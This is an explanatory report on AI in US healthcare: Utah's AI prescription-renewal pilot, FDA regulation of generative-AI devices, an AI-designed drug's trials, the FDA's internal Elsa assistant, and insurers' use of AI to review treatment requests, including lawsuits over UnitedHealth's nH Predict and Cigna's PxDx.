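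The state office reported that it had no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that the service may exclude people who have trouble using the internet, and that it doesn't help patients who discover at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has run out.

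The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the pilot agreement only afterwards, and called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. The board and the department have since formed a working group. The state has also tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care, according to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the board.

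The pilot also depends on the FDA not intervening, because Utah can suspend only its own rules and the agreement leaves federal law in force. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, argues in MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewing a prescription may count as practising medicine, which states regulate. If the FDA instead considered Doctronic's system an unauthorised device, Utah's permission would not protect the company.

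### What has followed in 2026

In October Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions, for acne. A doctor must review every case, as WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports. Even for acne, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, so this is a bigger step than allowing AI to renew a prescription, which repeats a decision a clinician has already made about the patient.

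Utah is considering about 40 more proposals for health pilots and working on permanent arrangements, including a licence modelled on a doctor's. Under that licence, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the system afterwards. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle says Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for relaxing rules.

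The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need authorisation from both the state and the FDA. Doctronic's system would not qualify because it has only the state's permission. The bill had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* still lists it as being in committee.

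In August the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's two main proposals. The agency would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts, from offering information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then test the device's competence somewhat as doctors are tested, with benchmark exams followed by trials on real patient data, supervised use and periodic re-examination.

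The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The proposals may require new legislation. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the authority to carry out the ideas.

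RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived, and they conflict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for their products' safety because, the groups argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them. Both sides have money at stake, since whoever is held accountable for a device's mistakes may have to pay for them.

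### An AI-designed drug still needs trials

AI can also design treatments, and then the limit is drug approval. Rentosertib is one of the most advanced examples. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it. The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a drug candidate, which it selected in early 2021.

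Testing in people has taken much longer. Safety studies began in earnest in 2022, the first patients received the drug in 2023, and the results of the phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Xu, Ren and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. In the three drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one side effect or other medical problem during treatment, compared with 71% on placebo. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

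The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo, which is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo), so the trial doesn't establish whether the drug works, let alone whether it prolongs life. When the results came out, the drug was still in mid-stage development, and the researchers called for larger and longer trials.

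Official review took very little of this time. In the United States, the FDA has 30 days to object before a company first tests a new drug in people. Once the company applies to sell the drug, the agency aims to decide within about a year, or about eight months for a priority drug. Companies spend most of the years in between recruiting patients, treating them and waiting to see what happens. If the FDA decided every application immediately, a drug like rentosertib would reach patients perhaps a year sooner.

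The two kinds of delay overlap, because companies design trials to produce the evidence that regulators demand. A regulator that accepted lung function after 12 weeks as sufficient proof would shorten development by years, but it would also approve drugs on results as uncertain as these.

### Permission without payment

An authorised AI tool can still go unused if no payer covers it. American doctors and hospitals bill for most services with standard codes. If a tool has no code, or insurers don't pay for its code, the buyer bears the cost. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for codes created for medical AI. The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 AI devices, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease,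 had passed 10,000 claims.

The count excludes tools that hospitals pay for from their own budgets, which probably include much of the software that helps radiologists read scans. It shows how rarely payers paid separately for AI, not how often doctors used it.

In 2020 Medicare began to offer hospitals a temporary extra payment of up to $1,040 per patient for software that spots signs of a stroke on a scan and alerts specialists. Paying per use gives hospitals a reason to adopt a tool, but also a reason to run it on patients who don't need it. In December 2025 Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year experiment that it planned to begin in July 2026. ACCESS pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with the help of technology, and full payment depends on patients' results, such as better control of blood pressure. In a companion pilot, the FDA offered to relax some device requirements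 for products used in the experiment, so companies could seek permission and payment together.

Rep. David Schweikert has also introduced a bill that would require the health department to issue guidance on Medicare payment for certain AI products, according to his office's *Congressman Introduces Bill That Would Allow AI To Replace Your Doctor* (2025).

Doctronic avoids the problem by charging patients directly. A renewal in Utah costs $4 (Medical Economics, 2026), and the company hopes insurance might eventually cover it. Few patients need an insurer's help with a $4 fee, but an AI service that cost hundreds of dollars would face the same gatekeepers as an expensive drug.

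### AI inside the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, to help them summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review documents. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, promoted AI as a way to speed up reviews. Faster reading could shorten the FDA's reviews, but not the clinical trials that precede them.

The public evidence on Elsa's accuracy is weak. CNN reported in July 2025 that FDA employees had seen it invent studies and misrepresent real ones, and the agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could make things up, as other language models can. The FDA replied that staff did not have to use it. These are anecdotes about an early version, and models have improved greatly since. But the agency launched Elsa without publishing an error rate, even though a wrong summary could affect every patient who might take the drug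 under review. The FDA could reasonably test Elsa with the benchmark examinations it now proposes for companies' products.

### How far to loosen the rules

People who want looser rules point to the harm patients suffer while they wait, which regulators rarely count. Utah's commerce department says that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses. Pavelle claims that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. He sells the proposed remedy, and his 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, whom faster renewals would not help. The pilot's results are better evidence. They suggest that software can handle most routine renewals about as a doctor would, and that its mistakes are more often refusals than unsafe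 approvals.

The American College of Physicians replies that renewals are less routine than they look. A doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, side effects and other drugs, and a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. Even if the AI agrees with a doctor who reads the same file, both may miss what an appointment would have revealed. Steady supervision also matters more for software than for one doctor, because a fault in a widely used system can affect many more patients than one doctor's bad habit. In Utah, an outside team that deliberately attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

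The case for loosening the rules is therefore strongest for renewals of familiar drugs, where a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the state can count the errors. Even there, Utah should have the independent evaluation before doctors stop checking every request. The case is weaker for first prescriptions, where the system might treat the wrong disease, and weakest for skipping drug trials, because those trials would show whether the treatment works.

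## How do insurers use AI to review treatment requests?

When a hospital asks a health plan to pay for a nursing-facility stay after a hip fracture, software may handle much of the review before a nurse or doctor at the plan looks at the request. Some of the most detailed public descriptions of this process come from insurers' answers to state regulators. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), collects those answers, including one insurer's account of software from a vendor called Cohere.

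### From the fax to the letter

The software first has to turn the request into usable data. Only 40% of prior authorization transactions are automated, and most of the rest rely on phone or fax, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the health technology institute PHTI on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and developers. Cohere's software converts faxed pages into text, divides the text by subject and extracts facts. For the woman with the broken hip, these facts might include the date of surgery, how far she can walk and what her therapist recommends.

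The next step is to find the plan's coverage criteria and compare them with those facts. The criteria vary widely between insurers. PHTI notes that at least one of four large insurers requires authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of them.

Cohere's software can then estimate the probability that the care is medically necessary by comparing the patient with past cases that clinicians decided. If the probability is above a preset threshold, the software approves the request immediately. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

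Software may also prepare the file for the reviewer by highlighting passages in the medical record or summarising the notes. Once the reviewer has decided, a language model can draft the decision letter. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers' tools often generate both recommendations and correspondence.

Newer products are meant to complete all of this during the appointment. In PHTI's example, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy. The software shows that the guideline supports 12, which it can approve immediately, and lists what the doctor would need to submit to get more. PHTI considers these products promising but too narrow to use widely yet.

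### Rules, predictions and generated text

A review system may combine several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. A fixed rule might approve a nursing-facility stay if the patient has spent three days as a hospital inpatient and needs daily therapy. It gives the same answer every time and anyone can check it, but it fails if a clerk enters the wrong dates or the rule's author didn't foresee the patient's situation. Cigna's PxDx, which compares claims with lists of accepted diagnoses, works roughly like this.

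A predictive model estimates a probability or a quantity from past cases. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, estimates the length of post-acute care. Such models can weigh many details at once, but they may offer little explanation for their results and can't account for facts missing from their data. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) gives the example of tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. These tools rarely have data on who could help the patient at home. For an 80-year-old woman who lives alone, that may matter more than anything in her chart.

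Language models can read and write free text, but they can also omit or invent details, or apply the wrong policy. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) warns that even experts find coverage rules hard to apply, and that many tools in use lack access to the authoritative text. A language model's mistakes can also carry over into other software. If it misses a note that a patient cannot stand without help, a predictive model using its output will score the patient as healthier than they are.

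### How many insurers use AI

The commissioners' survey covered 93 insurers in 16 states. The insurers received it in October 2024, and answers were due in January 2025. It found that 84% were using AI for some purpose. Mello and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, a broad category that includes efforts to prevent hospital readmissions. However, these three percentages match the survey's counts only if they include companies that planned to start within a year.

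| Use | Already using AI | Using it or planning to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 34 (37%) |
| Deciding claims | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) |

The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives different percentages, 29% for prior authorization and 62% for claims. These figures are consistent with leaving out companies that have no plans to use AI in each area. The totals also differ from the detailed answers, in which 29 of the 76 companies that sell individual policies reported that AI was already reviewing requests for approval, compared with 18 in the table. Some companies may have counted their vendors' software in one answer but not the other.

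Far fewer insurers reported using AI to deny requests. Nine of the 76 were using, planning or exploring AI that reviews requests for denial, and only four had it in operation.

The survey left out Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and employers' self-funded plans, which cover most of the patients discussed so far. It also defined AI in an unusual way that counted simple statistical models insurers have used for decades but excluded fixed scorecards.

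Adoption has almost certainly grown since. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations* cites a 2026 HealthEdge survey that found 91% of payers had adopted AI. HealthEdge sells software to payers, and the figure doesn't show how many use AI to decide requests. UnitedHealth's plan to invest $3 billion in AI in 2026 and 2027, partly to speed up prior authorization, is more concrete evidence of growth.

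Mello and colleagues discuss 21 tools in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, an article published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 and summarised in their policy brief. Most of the products they found serve either insurers or the hospitals and doctors who send them requests. Xsolis' *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management* reports that only three of the 21 combine prediction with text generation, three handle concurrent review, and two are "collaborative", meaning that both sides use the same system. Xsolis sells one of the tools, which falls into all three groups, so the company had a reason to choose those categories.

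The researchers relied on vendors' online descriptions, other published research and their own ethical assessments of tools used by staff at Stanford's hospitals. The article is therefore a good guide to what the tools are for and how they might fail, but it doesn't measure how often insurers' tools make mistakes. The researchers found that some Stanford staff who prepare insurance requests understood very little about how generative AI works. They suspect the same of insurers' claims staff, who often lack clinical training and work under severe time pressure.

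### Cheaper review makes more review worthwhile

A main concern in the article is that AI will make review so cheap that insurers do more of it. A payer gains from reviewing a type of request if *p* × *s* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the share of requests that review stops, *s* is the price of the treatment and *c* is the payer's cost per review. The break-even treatment price is therefore *c* ÷ *p*.

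PHTI reports an estimate that each treatment request costs the health plan $40 to $50 to review. If review costs $45 and stops a hypothetical 5% of requests, it pays for itself only on treatments that cost more than $900. If AI reduced the cost of review to a hypothetical $5, that threshold would fall to $100.

| Price of treatment | Expected saving per request | Payer's net gain at $45 per review | Payer's net gain at $5 per review |
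|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $7.50 | −$37.50 | $2.50 |
| $400 | $20 | −$25 | $15 |
| $2,000 | $100 | $55 | $95 |

The payer's calculation leaves out the doctor's office's costs, which PHTI estimates at $20 to $30 per submission. For the $400 treatment, the payer gains $15 per request while the office loses about $25. Together they lose about $10 per request, even if every treatment the payer refused was useless.

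AI can also reduce the doctor's costs, but it may lead to more exchanges with the insurer rather than cheaper ones. Several people at PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated systems send messages back and forth about the same request. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included.

High administrative costs have so far limited how much review makes sense. In the Part D study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that requiring authorization for every drug would not be worth the paperwork when each request takes about $22 of staff time. It might be worthwhile if each request cost a tenth as much.

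So far, though, insurers report doing less review. More than 50 health plans pledged in June 2025 to require authorization for fewer services, and AcademyHealth (2026) cites an industry progress report of 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations. Insurers have reasons to limit review that the calculation leaves out, such as angry doctors and the threat of new laws. A Medicare Advantage plan representative interviewed for *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* wanted to require authorization only "for a good reason". Cheaper review gives insurers an incentive to review more, but public pressure can outweigh it. A payer could also spend the savings on reading each file more carefully.

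### Past denials as the right answer

A model like Cohere's learns from clinicians' past decisions. In its training data, approved requests count as necessary care and denied requests as unnecessary care, even when the reviewer was wrong.

Appeals correct only a few of these examples. Suppose an insurer's records contain 100 wrongful denials. If patients appeal at the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%, and the insurer reverses all of the appealed denials and corrects its records, 88 or 89 will remain in the data as examples of unnecessary care. Testing the model on other past decisions won't reveal the problem, because a model that repeats the reviewers' mistakes will appear accurate.

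Training on past decisions can also make a model more consistent than a team of people. If one strict reviewer refuses what nine colleagues would approve, the model will tend to learn the majority's view. But it can't correct a mistake that the whole team makes. If a plan's reviewers have routinely refused nursing-facility stays to patients who could walk a certain distance, the model will learn to do the same. It may also keep applying old coverage rules after the insurer has changed them.

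Mello and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that predicts whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has always upheld its refusals of a certain drug, the software will predict that an appeal will fail, which gives doctors less reason to appeal and the insurer less reason to change its decisions.

A developer could instead train the model on the decisions of independent reviewers, or pay doctors to re-examine a random sample of old cases, including denials that nobody appealed. Either would give better examples, but they would be fewer and more expensive than the records the insurer already has.

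### Choosing what to predict

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from a different use of AI. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an algorithm that helped hospitals and insurers choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra support. Its developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict patients' future medical costs.

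The algorithm scored patients by their predicted health care costs. American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the bias.

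Software that reviews treatment requests has similar pitfalls. A model might predict how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility from how long earlier patients stayed. If those patients' plans stopped paying too early, the model will predict stays that are too short.

The researchers worked with the developer on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Testing for bias has also become more common. In the commissioners' survey, 63 of 84 insurers reported testing their models' results, and some infer patients' race from names and addresses for these tests. Some of the tests they named compare error rates between groups, but an insurer that measures errors against past costs or decisions can repeat the 2019 mistake. Other tests compare how often each group gets a favourable result, which can reveal a gap but can't show whether differences in medical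 need explain it.

News reports identified the 2019 algorithm as Optum's Impact Pro. At least one insurer still listed a tool called ImpactPro in the commissioners' survey, though its answer doesn't show what the current version predicts.

### Software that can only approve

Many insurers avoid the most obvious danger, automated refusals, by letting software only approve requests. Several told the commissioners that their vendors may automate only approvals. Of 84 companies asked what share of their AI acts without human intervention, 54 said none and another 27 said 5% or less. KFF, however, writes that AI can help insurers make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement". These accounts may differ partly because the companies were describing all their uses of AI, and because an insurer may classify an automatic approval as a fixed rule rather than as AI.

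Software that can approve requests but not deny them can reduce wrongful denials. In an invented example, a plan receives 1,000 requests, 900 of which meet its criteria, and its reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the valid requests they see. If they review every request, they wrongly refuse 90. If software first approves 600 of the valid requests, the other 300 go to reviewers, who wrongly refuse 30.

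The software still affects who those 30 patients are, because it selects which requests go to reviewers. Patients with unusual conditions or badly scanned records are more likely to be among the 30. The insurer can also change the number of wrongful refusals by moving the approval threshold. If it raises the threshold so that the software approves only 400 of the valid requests, reviewers see 500 and wrongly refuse 50, even though the software itself still refuses nobody.

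Reviewers may also become stricter because a larger share of the requests they see fail the criteria. In the example, 10% of all requests fail, compared with 25% of the 400 that first reached the reviewers. Reviewers also know that the software did not approve any of those 400. They would have to wrongly refuse 30% of the valid requests they see, up from 10%, before the plan refused as many valid requests as it did without the software.

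The summary may influence reviewers more than the score does. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary gives a reviewer an idea of the "right" answer before the review begins. Automation bias could make this worse, as could omissions from the summary. If it mentions that the woman with the broken hip walked 50 feet but leaves out that two people were holding her up, a careful reviewer could deny her request in good faith.

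Software that advises doctors during the appointment can reduce care without a denial. A doctor who wanted 18 therapy sessions may accept the 12 offered because asking for more takes work. The insurer then records an approval, and its denial rate goes down. That may be a good result if 12 sessions are enough, but the insurer's figures don't show whether they are.

### What insurers report and what outsiders can check

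AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, defends review by citing an estimate that 25% of American health spending is unnecessary, though that figure also includes fraud and poor coordination. Insurers say AI makes review faster and more consistent, and frees staff from routine cases. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine in ten requests, so there are many routine cases to automate.

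UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Tim Noel, told investors in April 2026 that doctors submit nearly 95% of requests electronically and that the company processes about half of those in real time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Such speed would help patients waiting for care, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from AI rather than electronic forms and fixed rules, or how the company handles difficult requests, where mistakes are more likely.

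In their own pilot, Optum Rx, UnitedHealth's pharmacy business, and the Cleveland Clinic reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. Using AI to flag a missing test result before the doctor submits the request should prevent many pointless denials, and this is probably the least controversial use of AI in the process. The drop in appeals is harder to interpret because it could reflect fewer wrongful denials or doctors requesting less.

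UnitedHealth also says that a board of clinicians and scientists checks its models for accuracy and fairness, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI vs. AI*. Outsiders can't easily verify this. Mello and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well AI works in insurance, and Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of unfair criticism but haven't shared the data that would support their case. Without that data, it is also hard for critics to show that AI has made refusals more common or less accurate.

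Xsolis says three peer-reviewed studies from 2025, by Baylor Scott & White, Yale New Haven Health and Mayo Clinic, validated its models' accuracy. Such studies are more useful than a vendor's own pilot, but these cover only one company's product, and a model can accurately predict reviewers' decisions even when those decisions are wrong.

Many insurers probably already have relevant evidence. In the commissioners' survey, 69 of 84 companies said they document how accurate their models' results are, and the other 15 said they don't. The commissioners agreed to keep each company's answers confidential, so patients can't find out what their own insurer said.

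## How often does automated review wrongly refuse care?

Insurers publish little about their software, so most of the public evidence on wrongful refusals comes from lawsuits and federal inspections. The lawsuits concern particular tools, but no court has yet decided whether any of those tools caused a wrongful denial. Federal inspectors have counted denials and appeals across most of Medicare Advantage without testing the software.

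### What nH Predict predicts

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and for some other insurers. It began working for UnitedHealth in July 2019. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million earlier patients in its database. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy and recovery to expect, how likely the patient is to return to hospital, what help the patient will need afterwards and where similar patients went when they left.

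Suppose nH Predict estimates that the woman with the broken hip will stay 17 days. The company says a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan her discharge and to help choose the date of her next medical necessity review. At that review, the coordinator can extend her coverage or refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only a medical director can refuse coverage, and the company says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company has 122 medical directors and about 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays.

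This account is based on declarations by the company's own staff. Even if the account is accurate, the prediction can still affect coverage because it influences when someone next reviews whether the woman qualifies. A short estimate leads to an earlier review, which gives a reviewer an earlier chance to wrongly end her stay.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. Such a target would make the projections much more influential. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, and no court has ruled on what the target meant or how managers applied it.

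One percent of a 17-day estimate is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, nearly everyone would have had to leave on the predicted day, and no forecast of recovery from a broken hip is that accurate. If it applied to an average across many patients, individual stays could vary more, but patients who left early would have to offset anyone who stayed a week longer than predicted. Either way, staff would have had a reason to treat the predicted stay as a limit.

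### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) summarizes the complaint's account of what followed. A doctor ordered intensive physical therapy in June. Around 20 July, after about 19 days of covered rehabilitation, UnitedHealth stopped paying, saying he no longer needed the facility and could leave safely. Lokken lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later.

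Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke that October, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of post-acute care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but after 40 days the insurer stopped paying again. His care cost more than $70,000 over ten months.

The two men's estates sued in November 2023, and other patients have since joined. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it. They also allege that the company issued new denials to patients who won their appeals, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court. UnitedHealth replied that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and that the suit has no merit.

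In a 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case proceed. Patients must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of these patients had. At this stage, Tunheim had to assume the allegations were true, without deciding whether they were. On that assumption, he waived the requirement because finishing the process would be futile and waiting could do irreparable harm.

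Tunheim also held that federal Medicare law overrides five of the seven claims. The remaining two are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. They depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. A verdict for either side would therefore not establish how often UnitedHealth wrongly refuses care. The patients could win by showing that software made decisions the contract had reserved for clinicians, even if most of those decisions were medically correct, and they could lose if physicians made the decisions, even if the physicians were often wrong.

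The suit has at least forced UnitedHealth to hand over records. In the Minnesota court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required documents going back to 2017. They include material on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how much UnitedHealth expected to save by buying naviHealth, how managers evaluated and disciplined coordinators, and what the company's internal AI Review Board wrote about the tool. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the patients got at least some of what they wanted in six of seven categories.

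Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, rules or underlying data. The patients' experts can study how staff used the tool, but without those materials they will struggle to rerun the model and test its forecasts. Elkins also left open whether the company uses the tool to decide coverage, which is the central factual dispute. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to collect the records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

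The patients have since argued, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had paid for. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the Minnesota court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

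*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to treat the case as a class action and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September, Elkins told the parties to propose new dates, so a trial may come later.

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and faces a similar suit in Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana*. Georgetown Law, which tracks health care litigation, lists the case as still at the written-argument stage.

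### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks claims against lists of accepted diagnoses. Claims are requests for payment, so a denial usually leaves someone with a bill rather than without treatment.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats ProPublica's figures.

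Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs who later sued misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

The speed strongly suggests that doctors did not read patients' records, but it is weak evidence that the denials were wrong. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor could spend ten minutes reviewing the claim and still deny it. How often PxDx makes mistakes depends on whether Cigna's lists match its plans' coverage terms and whether doctors' offices enter the right codes. A patient with a qualifying illness could be denied because of a mistyped code, even though a quick look at the medical record could have caught the error.

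Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let only part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the claims for wrongly denied benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed three patients' claims because Cigna said PxDx had never evaluated them.

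The remaining claims concern Cigna's duties as a plan administrator and California's unfair competition law. As in Minnesota, the court is examining how the insurer made its decisions more than whether each patient should have been covered. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the parties were sharing witnesses with a second PxDx suit in Connecticut. They proposed that the patients seek class-action status by 29 October. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027.

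### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The Lokken complaint alleges that patients who appealed UnitedHealth's denials won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts in September 2026 described nH Predict as an AI with a 90% error rate, but that number is the alleged overturn rate on appeal.

If 0.2% is the share of denials, then out of 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 and won about 180. Those victories amount to 0.18% of all denials. The other 99,800 might nearly all have been correct, or nearly all wrong, and the appeals can't show which. (The complaint's wording, as Payerchin reports it, could also mean 0.2% of all policyholders, most of whom never need a nursing facility. In that case a much larger share of denied patients appealed.)

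The appeals figure also doesn't measure the software's accuracy. Finding the error rate of a length-of-stay forecast would require comparing the predicted days with the days patients needed. An appeal reviews the insurer's decision to stop paying, which may have resulted from the forecast, the coordinator's or medical director's judgment, or a missing page in the file.

The amended complaint separately alleges that more than 80% of refusals of advance approval were reversed on appeal. That is about the overturn rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole, so it doesn't suggest that UnitedHealth's refusals were worse than other insurers'.

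### Bounds on wrongful nursing-facility denials

Better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), in which the health department's Office of Inspector General examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it covered have 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of post-acute and long-term care clinicians.

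The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. Out of 10,000 requests, that makes 1,200 denials. Nobody appealed 984 of them, and the insurers reversed about 205 of the other 216 and upheld about 11. The insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of all their denials.

The share of denials that were wrong depends heavily on those 984. In the table, every reversal counts as a wrongful denial, and the assumption about the rest varies.

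| Share of the 984 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials out of 1,200 | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 205 | 17% |
| 13% | 333 | 28% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% |

The last row applies if people appeal more or less at random. Experts found the 13% rate in an older sample of denials for all kinds of care. The true figure is probably somewhere between the first row and the last, but that range is not very helpful.

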